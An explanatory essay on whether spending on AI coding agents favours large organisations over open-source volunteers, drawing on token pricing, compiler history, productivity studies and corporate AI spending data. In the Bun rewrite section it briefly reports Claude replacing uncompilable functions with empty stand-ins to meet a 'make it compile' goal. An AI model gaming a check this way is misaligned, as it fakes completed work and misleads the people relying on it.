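# Whether AI-driven programming favours those with the largest model budgets, and what that means for open-source software

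## The cost of programming and the case for concern

In AI-driven programming, a person gives instructions to a language model, which writes, tests and corrects the code. The companies with the most capable models charge by use, so how much of this programming a person can do depends partly on money. Some developers conclude that the best software will come from whoever can spend the most on models, and that volunteers and small projects will fall behind. Others expect cheap models that anyone can download to close the gap. The dispute matters especially for open-source software, whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the source code, because volunteers and small teams write much of it and companies of every size depend on it.

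### Agents, tokens and models

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and providers charge per token. A *coding agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model reads files, edits code, runs the tests and reads the results. In January 2026 antirez, who created the open-source database Redis, described a week of working this way. Some of Redis's tests failed only now and then because of timing problems and network deadlocks, which are tedious to track down by hand. The agent Claude Code kept working until it had reproduced the failures, inspected the state of the running processes and fixed the bugs. He also gave it the design document for changes he had made to Redis's internals over the preceding weeks, and it reproduced the work in about twenty minutes.

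An agent processes far more tokens than the finished code contains, because at each step it sends the model the task, the relevant files and a record of the steps so far. An agent that takes fifty steps and processes 100,000 tokens at each would use five million tokens. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* gives a price of $10 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable, so this would cost $50 before any discount for repeated text. A *model budget* is how much a person or organisation can spend on model use in a given period, measured in money or tokens.

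Claude Fable is a *frontier model*, one of the most capable available at a given date, and companies usually offer such models only as a paid service. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) anyone can download and run, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. Many users of open-weight models still pay a hosting company by the token. A *local model* is an open-weight model run on the user's own hardware, so the user pays for the machine and its electricity. Open-weight models have so far matched the scores of the best closed models some months later, and that delay is the *lag*.

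### What programming tools used to cost

Programmers have paid for their tools before. In the 1980s a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, was often a commercial product. Compilers for personal computers commonly sold for just under £500, and vendors set prices based on what a senior engineer had authority to spend, according to Shape of Code's *Maximizing profit selling C compilers* (2016). By 1990 Sun Microsystems was separately selling the C compiler that had previously come with its workstations. The list price was $2,000, with a promotion at $500, according to a letter from Sun's compiler manager that Talvola shared in *Letter about GCC in SunExpert* (1990). Compilers for the chips inside printers and network switches cost more still. In *History of popularity of C (GCC/Cygnus)* (2020), Gilmore remembers competitors charging $10,000 per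 programmer. Operating systems were expensive too, and O'Reilly's *A Brief History of Linux* puts the price of AT&T's Unix for a single personal computer at about $1,500.

Free tools removed most of this cost for individual programmers. Richard Stallman released the first version of GCC, then called the GNU C Compiler, on 22 March 1987. According to the announcement, reproduced in GCC's published project history, anyone with a network connection could copy the compiler for free, and others could order it on tape for $150. *The Early Free Unixes* recounts that Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, used the Free Software Foundation's tools to start work on Linux, a free Unix-like system, in 1991.

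GCC mattered even when it was not the best compiler. In 1988 it was 20% slower than Sun's own compiler on Sun's SPARC processor, and over the next year or so a developer named Michael Tiemann brought it to within 5%. In the 1990 letter Sun's manager listed several advantages of the paid compiler but still called GNU C "a true competitor". Improving GCC still cost money, which Cygnus, the company where Gilmore worked, raised by charging chipmakers to adapt it to new processors. Cygnus charged programmers no per-seat fee, and eventually spent about $12 million a year on free software.

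Projects like GCC accept only some of the changes people offer. On most of them today, a contributor copies the code, edits the copy and submits a *pull request*, a proposed change for review. Automated tests usually run first. Then a *maintainer*, who decides what enters the project, reads the change and accepts it, sends it back or rejects it. A contributor who disagrees may publish a separate version, called a fork. A group of GCC developers did this in 1997 because years of their work had never made it into the official version, and by April 1999 their fork had become the official version. At Cygnus, a senior engineer spent much of his time merging changes between the company's compiler and the public one. Review and merging therefore took skilled labour even when people wrote every line by hand, and an agent that writes code faster does not by itself reduce that labour.

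### The argument

The concern about model budgets is that charges for tokens bring back the cost that GCC and Linux removed. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Competitive software work comes to need frontier models.
2. More spending on models buys more software, or better software.
3. The ability to spend is very unequal.
4. Cheaper models do not close the gap.

If all of these assumptions hold, software from well-funded organisations pulls ahead of software from everyone else. Some of them have to hold in a fairly strong form. Spending must keep paying off at high levels, because if the returns flatten out at a sum a hobbyist can afford, it hardly matters that a company can spend a thousand times as much. The argument also fails if a cheap model that trails the frontier is good enough for the work people want to do, much as GCC was when it trailed Sun's compiler by a few percent.

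The link between spending and results is recent. In April 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could still write in *Power to the people* that "Money can't buy better ChatGPT", since Bill Gates used the same GPT-4o as everyone else. Karpathy thought the future depended on how much more performance a lot of money could buy than a little. Larger models widen that gap, as do computing for longer on each problem and combining many runs. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, narrows it. Coding agents let buyers turn extra spending directly into more computation, by running one agent for longer or twenty at once. By April 2026 coding tools were using far more tokens than before, and LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, described Claude-based work that often needed metered billing on top of the subscription.

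Some of the more striking testimony for the premise that competitive work needs frontier models comes from antirez, an open-source developer. In July 2026 he was preparing a change to save memory in Redis, and he expected Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 to find far more errors in it than his own review would. He still reviewed the code out of respect for users, but called the exercise mostly pointless. If he is right, a project without access to such models will ship bugs that a richer project catches. But this is one programmer's expectation, and a model somewhat behind the frontier might catch most of the same bugs. He was also writing free software for running open-weight models on local machines.

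### Access and scale

*Programming used to be free*, an essay by purplesyringa, presents the concern from a learner's point of view. It followed the appearance of Mythos, a powerful model that its developer kept private. The author began programming as a child in the early 2010s, in QBasic on an obsolete computer, and went on to PHP and C++ with free compilers, tutorials and hosting. The concessions that companies usually make would have been little help, because trials end after a month, student plans require documents that a child cannot supply, and free tiers add limits for someone who already faces many. Even a $1 charge would have put programming out of this learner's reach.

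Free models that run at home do not obviously help such a child either. GCC might take five minutes on a weak machine instead of two, but a language model is unusable on a machine without enough memory or a graphics processor. This raises the fear of a return to what purplesyringa calls the "plutocracy of 1970s", when only large companies and universities could afford the best software.

The history is less clear-cut than the essay suggests. In the mid-to-late 1980s a company called Zorland won a large share of the market with a good C compiler at £29, according to Shape of Code. The high prices are also uncertain. The essay gives $10,000 for the source code of AT&T's Unix, but Klara Systems describes the $995 price of a commercial rival, BSD/386, as a 99% discount, which would put AT&T's price nearer $100,000. The comparison still holds, because a child with no money could not have bought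 even the £29 compiler.

A more serious objection is that free compilers and tutorials are still available. A middle schooler can learn Python on a family iPad, as purplesyringa grants, but cannot practise directing agents. How much that matters depends on whether programming becomes the work of directing agents and skills learned by hand lose their value. antirez thinks programming has already changed, but he still advises young programmers to build a small interpreter or database themselves, which requires no model budget. He also says that nobody yet knows how well the next generation will need to understand the code.

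Jason Willems (2026), in *Vibe Coding Didn't Democratize Software, It Tokenized It*, is more concerned with people who can already build things. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it.) Open source had given individuals the same operating systems, databases and tools as a Fortune 500 company, and small teams could beat large ones because large ones lost time to meetings and coordination. With agents, planning, coding, testing and documentation all use metered tokens, so a developer's token budget limits how many times they can try again and how many approaches they can explore at once. An independent programmer might run an agent for a few minutes, while a rich company runs dozens in parallel for days without losing time to meetings. Willems concludes that vibe coding lowers the barrier to entry but raises the barrier to scale, and expects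 the gap to widen once investors stop subsidising token prices.

That essay, from February 2026, contains no measurements, and its company with dozens of agents was a projection from early experiments at the AI laboratories. But open-source developers are familiar with the shortage it describes. Peter Steinberger, creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw, joked in a talk reported in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that tokens had been his main constraint the year before, and that he had fixed this by joining OpenAI.

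The two essays describe different harms. A generous free plan might fully resolve purplesyringa's complaint without addressing the one about scale. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between availability, quality and quantity. *Availability* is whether a person can use an agent at all, which depends on price, know-how and whether anyone offers the service. *Quality* is how capable the agent is, including its speed, reliability and access to tools. *Quantity* is how many agents the person can run. The child with no money lacks availability, while the independent developer has an agent, perhaps a very good one, but can't run enough of them.

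Sharp and colleagues note that several limited agents may outperform a single better one, particularly when they differ in their models, instructions or functions. But very similar agents increasingly duplicate each other's output as more are added, and the return on adding them can fall sharply. This is a problem for the argument about scale, which holds only if a company's fortieth agent is still worth having.

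Willems thinks the outcome could be avoided under three conditions. First, model progress would level off, so that training costs are spread over time and spending no longer separates developers. Second, open models would stay competitive; even slightly weaker ones would limit what closed providers can charge. Third, models would run on local machines, where another attempt costs almost nothing.

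Models did not level off in the first half of 2026 in any way that a working programmer could notice. antirez dated his loss of faith in code review to GPT-5.5 and said that Fable and GPT-5.6 had deepened it. Even if a plateau or an excellent open model evened out quality, a company could still run a hundred copies where a volunteer runs one. Local inference helps more with quantity, since the owner of a machine can leave it working all night, but one machine can only do so much at a time. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as Sharp and colleagues point out, computing power and engineering skill become the limits, and richer organisations have more of both.

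### The opposing view

Many programmers think that agents favour small teams and lone developers. Karpathy argued in 2025 that broad but merely adequate expertise is worth more to a lone developer than to a large company, which could always hire a specialist for each task. antirez expects language models to give small teams a chance against bigger companies, as open source did in the 1990s. He fears centralisation, but he observes that open models, especially Chinese ones, keep competing despite being behind, and he doubts that the leading laboratories hold any secret that others cannot work out. *foot gun for sale* goes further and predicts that powerful personal computers will run large open models fast enough to make OpenAI and Anthropic unnecessary. Some of this has already happened. In *Getting ready for local inference* (2026), a developer uses the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash at home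 for programming and server administration, and finds it neither brilliant nor fast but reliable, much like Claude Sonnet 3.5 on first use the year before. Either side could cite that report, since the developer now gets the quality of a paid model for the price of electricity, but a year later. In *Low-resource open source developers pretty much screwed now*, a FreeBSD forum thread, one developer complains that a $20 subscription does not go far and that suitable hardware costs about $3,500. Another replies that hobby programming does not depend on language models, and that going without will push people to develop their own skills.

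These disagreements are largely about facts. "Whether a model some months behind is enough" examines the claim that competitive work needs frontier models, and "Security, where defenders and attackers both spend" examines the same claim where an opponent's budget also matters. "What a larger model budget buys" presents the evidence on what spending achieves. "Who spends how much, and where prices are going" measures the inequality, and "How open-source developers get access to frontier models" covers the free access programmes that might reduce it. "How far open-weight models trail the frontier" and "Running a coding model on one's own hardware" test whether cheaper models close the gap. The sections on maintainers' work and on copying and rewriting software cover pressures that open-source projects would face even if model budgets were equal.

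## What a larger model budget buys

The concern about model budgets holds only if extra spending keeps improving results well beyond what a volunteer can afford. A large budget buys a lot of software when a task comes with reliable tests, but much less in everyday company work. There, the heaviest spenders merge about twice as many pull requests as developers who spend almost nothing, while spending about six hundred times as much.

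### How an agent's bill grows

Because an agent resends the record of its work at every step, its bill grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds k tokens to this record. The first step processes k tokens, the second 2k, the third 3k, and a task of T steps processes

k + 2k + … + Tk = kT(T + 1)/2

input tokens in total. At 4,000 tokens a step, fifty steps come to 5.1 million tokens, although the record itself is only 200,000 tokens long at the end. A hundred steps come to 20.2 million. Doubling the length of a task therefore roughly quadruples the input.

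Providers reduce the bill by *caching*, which means storing text the model has already processed and charging less when the agent sends it again. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, lists Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus in its report on the first half of 2026. Per million tokens, new input costs about $5, input stored for five minutes costs $6.25, rereading stored input costs $0.50, and output costs $25. In the fifty-step task, the agent stores 200,000 tokens and rereads 4.9 million, so the input costs $3.70 instead of $25.50. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens at each step, the output adds $1.25.

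The table applies the same calculation to other models, using the input prices that *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* listed on 30 June 2026. It excludes output costs and assumes that all Claude models have the same price ratios as Opus, and that Composer, a cheaper model from the coding-tool company Cursor, has no storage charge.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | 50 steps, no caching | 50 steps, cached | 100 steps, cached |
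|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $10.00 | $51.00 | $7.40 | $24.80 |
| Claude Opus | $5.00 | $25.50 | $3.70 | $12.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.00 | $15.30 | $2.22 | $7.44 |
| Composer | $0.50 | $2.55 | $1.08 | $4.16 |

Caching makes long tasks much cheaper, but their cost still grows faster than their length. The bill with caching more than triples when a task goes from 50 steps to 100. With Claude's discounts, rereading costs more than new text once a task passes 26 steps. List prices can also overstate the difference in cost between models. Fable's input price is twenty times Composer's, but Fable costs about seven times as much on the 50-step task, because Anthropic charges 10% of the input price for cached text and Cursor charges 40%.

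Real bills are similar. In Jellyfish's data, cached reads make up 96% of all tokens and model output 0.4%. Writing to and reading from the cache accounts for about 83% of the cost. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, reports similar shares from Cursor and says that working without caching would cost ten times as much. At Opus prices, those shares imply closer to five times, which is still a large extra cost for anyone whose home-made agent lacks a cache.

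Users can also cut the bill by keeping the record short. Five ten-step sessions process 1.1 million tokens in total, about a fifth of what one fifty-step session processes. But each new session has to relearn the code, and Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, found that this took agents significant time on large projects. Cutting unneeded output saves tokens without this drawback. The startup described in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* noticed that its agents were reading pages of detailed test output when they needed only the word "success".

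### Better models, longer runs and more attempts

Someone with money to spare can use a better model, let the agent work for longer, or run several agents at once.

The best direct evidence on better models comes from a small randomised pilot by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot tested only one task, with a score that an agent could easily measure. Still, Fable's tokens cost only twice as much as Opus's, which is probably a small expense for an employer saving three and a half hours of an engineer's time. A volunteer saves the same hours but has no wage savings to offset the cost of the tokens.

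Cursor's usage data also suggest that a better model offsets part of its higher price. Gergely reports that a request to Opus 4.7 cost nearly ten times as much as one to Composer 2.5, but only about five times as much per line of code that users accepted. This is weak evidence about quality, because Cursor sells Composer and users may accept lines without checking them.

For some projects, only a better model helps. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested successive Claude models by having them write a C compiler. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining faults, but new features and fixes often broke what already worked, so more tokens for the same model would probably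 not have helped much.

OpenAI regularly sees its coding agent, Codex, work on a single task for more than six hours, often while staff sleep. In Jellyfish's data on the longest 1% of sessions, agents that people mostly left alone produced about eleven times as many net lines of code as agents that people often interrupted. Leaving an agent alone may not be what makes it productive, since people are more likely to interrupt one that is going wrong.

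Running several agents can mean giving them all the same task and keeping the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success, ten give 89% and twenty give 99%. The second ten attempts cost as much as the first ten but add less than ten percentage points.

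This arithmetic is fairly favourable to people with small budgets. Four attempts by a model that succeeds 20% of the time are as likely to produce a success as one attempt by a model that succeeds 59% of the time, so the weaker model is the better buy if it costs a fifth as much. Waiting also saves money. Someone who makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first success pays for 1/p attempts on average, or five at a 20% success rate. A company that launches twenty at once pays for all twenty but gets its answer sooner.

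But real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 20%, but ten attempts at each task bring it only to about 50%, because more attempts don't help with the half it cannot do. If it had a 20% chance on every task, ten attempts would bring it to 89%.

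The formula also applies only if somebody can recognise a success. If a test wrongly passes a fraction f of bad attempts, a passing attempt is correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f). With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1 this is 71%, and running more attempts does not raise it. Reducing f to 0.01 raises it to 96%. The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. At p = 0.02 and f = 0.1, only 17% of passing attempts are correct. For this reason, Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and similar feedback, and he concluded that the check has to be "nearly perfect".

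Agents can also divide a large job between them. This worked well for Carlini while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect a single task, so all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that different agents ran into different bugs. Few people work at this scale. Jellyfish found that 84% of active users never ran more than two agents at once, and that even those who launched four or more spent over 80% of their session time attending to one.

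### Three projects and their bills

In May 2026 Anthropic engineers used Claude to translate Bun, an open-source program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about fifty automated workflows that ran over eleven days, with around 64 copies of Claude working at the peak. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Sumner, who created Bun, thinks the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, and that realistically it would not have been done without Claude.

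The work used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion of cached input and 690 million of output, which Sumner prices at about $165,000. That total is consistent with prices per million tokens of $10 for new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. At those prices, the cached input cost $72,000, more than twice as much as the output, and without caching the total would have been about $814,000. Sumner did not have to pay this, because people who work at Anthropic do not pay for their tokens, as Willison (2026) points out.

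Bun's tests made the project possible. They contained over a million checks and were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. The tests did not prevent every shortcut. When the goal was to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins. This stopped a few hours after Sumner changed the reviewing agents' instructions. The team has since fixed 19 errors that the translation introduced, and the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

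Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, is unconvinced by the rewrite. It cost $15,000 a day, more than many open-source maintainers can afford, and that figure does not seem to include the machines that ran the tests. By 27 July, more than ten weeks after the Rust code entered the main version, Bun still had no numbered release based on it. The number of open pull requests from Bun's own bot had also risen, from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475. These are fair reasons to doubt that the job was finished in eleven days. But Anthropic had been shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code since 17 June, so it was already in heavy use.

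GitHub moved more slowly when it rebuilt the software that runs its coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the project, which Toub says "wasn't affordable before agents". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it produced over 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, using around $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's own time. Toub did most of the work with a team's support, and estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. They replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way, so users never faced a sudden switch.

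Carlini's compiler was the cheapest of the three. Sixteen agents wrote its 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It is not a replacement for GCC, because it still relied on GCC for some steps and the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, called it a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes.

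The three bills work out at roughly 15 to 21 cents per line of code. At that rate a 10,000-line program would cost $1,500 to $2,100, although a small program might well cost less per line because the agents have less to reread. The figures leave out the labour of three very experienced engineers, and they come from work that suits agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex notes that in a rewrite the old program serves as the specification, though agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. New software often has no such reference, and no test can settle how an interface should feel. Carlini's agents did start from nothing, but they had existing test suites and GCC to check against. (Public tests make it easier to copy open-source projects too, which "Copying, rewriting and the reasons to publish source code" takes up.)

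The concern about budgets is justified for this kind of work, because a volunteer who maintains a well-tested project already has the tests and knows the code, and lacks only the $165,000.

### Spending and output in ordinary work

Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers everyday programming by 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. ("Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, on the theory that more use brings more success.) The lowest-spending fifth of developers used about $3 worth of tokens each over the quarter and merged 11 pull requests on average, while the highest-spending fifth used $1,822 worth each and merged 23. The difference works out to about $150 of extra spending per additional pull request.

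Economists describe a relationship like this by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in output that goes with a 1% change in spending. Between these two groups it is

ln(23/11) / ln(1,822/3) ≈ 0.12.

At that rate, ten times the spending is associated with about 30% more merged pull requests. The estimate depends heavily on the $3 figure, which is so low that those developers must have written most of their code without agents. If they had spent $30 and merged the same number, the elasticity would be 0.18.

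Jellyfish also reports that heavy users got about twice the output while using nearly ten times as many tokens per pull request. The median developer used 7 million tokens per pull request, and the top tenth used 69 million. Developers who merge twice as many pull requests at ten times the tokens each use about twenty times as many tokens in total, which implies an elasticity of about 0.23. It would be about 0.3 if the tenfold difference were in total tokens.

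Both figures are averages over a curve that is steep at first and then nearly flat. In separate data from 324 companies, Jellyfish found that the first 0.7 million tokens were associated with almost 11 pull requests per million. Each later step in token use was associated with well under one per million, and one step with slightly fewer pull requests than the step before it. The startup with the $10,000 weekly bill had a similar experience. One of its founders was producing as many as 30 pull requests in a day, but when the company looked at the cost, it cut spending sharply within a couple of days and kept most of its speed.

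None of this measures what would happen if a particular developer received a larger budget. Productive and enthusiastic developers may merge more pull requests and also use agents more, which would make tokens look more useful than they are. Tokens can also look less useful than they are, because a hard problem may take many tokens and end in a single pull request. Some companies rank staff by token use, and *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) cites reports of developers running agents on nonsense projects to climb the rankings. Those tokens count as spending but produce nothing. Jellyfish sells tools for managing token costs, so it has a commercial interest in finding waste.

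Merged pull requests are a poor measure of value, because correcting a spelling mistake can count as much as preventing a security breach. Developers can also split the same work into more pull requests, and agents make that easy. A prototype that shows a feature is not worth building may save months of work without producing a merged change. Jellyfish suggests that such prototyping may be one reason returns appear to fall.

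The value of a change also depends on who is making it. Jellyfish calculates that heavy spending is worthwhile once a merged pull request brings in about $69 of revenue, and comfortably so at $100. A company with paying customers can often reach that threshold, but a volunteer project with no revenue never can, even if its software is more useful. Some of what improves results takes more care than money. Developers who put more work into written instructions for their agents merged about 29% more pull requests per week for each doubling of that effort, though this too is a correlation.

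The data are weak evidence about projects like the Bun port. Even the top fifth averaged only about $600 a month, and most of them were presumably supervising one or two agents themselves. Returns may well flatten at that level because a person can supervise only so much, then improve again for someone who relies mostly on tests to check the agents' work.

### Output before and after adopting agents

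Other studies compare work with and without AI tools. This avoids some of the problems of comparing heavy and light spenders, but it does not measure what a larger budget buys.

METR ran the best-known trial of whether AI speeds up programmers in early 2025, with tools that are now long out of date. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, one of the participants, and METR randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each one. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

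*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. The trial had also become hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one described avoiding work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR (2026) therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than the trial found.

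Other METR estimates are much higher, and METR treats them with caution. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured. METR (2026) also used a language model to judge 5,305 records of agent sessions by seven of its staff, and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. Its researcher regards these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

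*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source repositories before and after their first agent-written pull request, using similar repositories as controls. In 401 projects with no visible earlier use of AI, agents raised monthly commits (saved changes) by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 projects that already used AI coding assistants, the average effect was close to zero, and after six months both measures had fallen below what the comparison predicted. Code complexity rose in both groups, which can make later maintenance harder. Most of these projects adopted agents in mid-2025, so the results may understate what current agents can do. The group that already used assistants was small, and its code complexity had started to rise before the first agent-written pull request.

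In the largest study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all, using Jellyfish data from about 700 companies up to March 2026. Agents raised the lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks, which the companies recorded once the work was in use, did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often sent the code back for changes, which suggests that reviewing limits how much of the extra code becomes finished work. A bigger token budget does not remove that limit unless agents can also take over the reviewing. Until they can, a company can hire more reviewers, while a volunteer project has to find people willing to review code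 unpaid.

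## Who spends how much, and where prices are going

The argument about model budgets also depends on those budgets being very unequal, and among companies they are. In October 2026, the heaviest spenders on AI in the United States paid over 600 times as much per employee as the typical firm that buys AI. But that typical firm paid only about $16 per employee, less than a hobbyist pays for a $20 subscription. The gap that could hurt volunteers is therefore the one between them and the small group of companies that spend the most.

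### The gap between companies

The most regular measurements come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Its AI Index covers more than 70,000 US businesses that use Ramp. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) gives the number as over 85,000 by November. Ramp ranks businesses by monthly AI spending per employee and publishes the figure for the median firm and the medians within the top 1% and top 10%. The table draws on Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (the June edition), its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* for July, and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) for October.

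| | Top 1% | Top 10% | Median firm | Top 1% relative to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June edition | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 | 655 times |
| July | $7,400, later revised to $7,976 | $650 | $11.95 | 619 to 667 times |
| October | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 | 625 times |

The ratio has been steadier than the dollar amounts. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the top 1% at $7,205 in August and warned that this figure is volatile, because the group is small and late transactions change it. The October jump needs the same caution. Kharazian calls it a 9% rise, which implies about $9,400 in September. Yet a week earlier, SaaStr had said that spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July. Ramp must have revised at least one of those months by a lot.

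Ramp's figures also include spending on things other than programming. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions, coding agents, rented graphics processors and tokens used by a company's own software. A startup whose product calls a model for every customer would therefore rank as a heavy spender even if its programmers used few tokens. Dividing by all employees, however, understates spending per programmer at a company where few people write code. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, while customer support's share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%.

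Spending is as concentrated as the table suggests. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, and that most of these businesses are venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services. *AI交易裂缝扩大*, by 许, cites a separate estimate by the research firm YipitData that Anthropic's top 1% of customers provided 46% of its August revenue, up from 25% a year earlier.

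*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports a much smaller gap. In March 2026, executives estimated what their firms would spend on AI over the whole year, including hardware, training and IT support. More than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee, and the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800, or 14 times as much.

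Much of the difference arises because the sources report different points in the spending distribution. The survey's $2,800 is the minimum for the top tenth of firms, while Ramp's figure for the top 10% is the middle of that group. Ramp's best-known figure is for the top 1%, for which the survey has no equivalent. Per month, the survey's median is at most $17 and its top tenth starts at $233, against $11 and $611 in Ramp's June edition. The two sources roughly agree about ordinary firms. They differ near the top partly because Ramp's customers are not a random sample of employers, and partly because the executives surveyed made their forecasts before most of the year's growth. The survey also includes extreme spenders. When Barrero and colleagues limited the influence of the top 1% of answers, the average fell from $3,108 to $2,068 per employee.

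Interviews at 15 companies in spring 2026 suggest that a company's size is a poor guide to what its programmers can spend on AI. Gergely found a games studio of about 5,000 people that had not rolled out Claude Code because $200 a month per developer seemed too expensive. At a financial technology company of the same size, some developers were spending $500 a day. A startup of about 15 people had gone from $200 to $3,000 a month per developer in half a year, while a small European company without outside investors was moving from Claude Opus to the cheaper Sonnet.

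Large buyers do not get tokens much more cheaply. Discounts at Cursor started at around 5% for companies spending over $1 million, and Gergely spoke to companies that paid Anthropic more than $5 million a year and got no discount. A volunteer who pays by the token can buy far fewer tokens, but pays nearly the same price for each.

### Companies that set limits

In early 2026 the trend was to spend more. In February the software company StrongDM recommended spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day, according to *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*. By June several large companies were cutting back. Uber had ranked staff by AI use and spent its annual AI budget in about four months. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, with exceptions on request, according to 江瀚视野 (2026), in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*,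 lists Meta, AT&T and Walmart among the companies restricting use, and says Amazon had dropped its usage leaderboard.

Apple followed in October, cutting the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) adds that Apple was considering $100 and that some teams had only $25. The lowest reported allowance was $29 a month at the consulting firm Accenture, where some people had been spending up to $1,000 (Cox, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*, 2026). Accenture denied that this was a firm limit. The $29 comes from central funds, and anything above it needs approval from a project's budget (Waterschoot, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, 2026).

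Companies would be unlikely to set such limits if they could see that the last few hundred dollars were worth spending. Uber's experience suggests that many of those dollars were wasted. Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that weekly agent requests in August were 9.4 times their February level, although total AI spending had been stable since April. Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models, stopped interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens and showed engineers the running cost. It also kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes. The cost of a thousand requests to the same model fell by nearly 34% from its April peak. These figures come from Uber and don't measure whether the requests produced anything useful.

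But the limits are high. An Apple engineer who spends $200 on each of 21 working days spends $4,200 a month, or 210 times the price of a $20 subscription. If returns flatten only around that level, the concern that larger budgets bring an advantage still holds. A company's limit also depends as much on what it can measure as on the returns it gets. About half of the companies in Gergely's interviews were letting spending rise while they tried to work out its effects, and one healthcare company of about 500 people wanted its developers to spend more.

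Companies have been reluctant to pay for the very best model. In its first month, Claude Fable 5 made up 6% of the Anthropic tokens businesses bought and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic models. These figures come from a Ramp sample that leans slightly towards technology companies. Businesses still paid for models near the top. In October, Opus, Fable, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra together accounted for 69.5% of spending.

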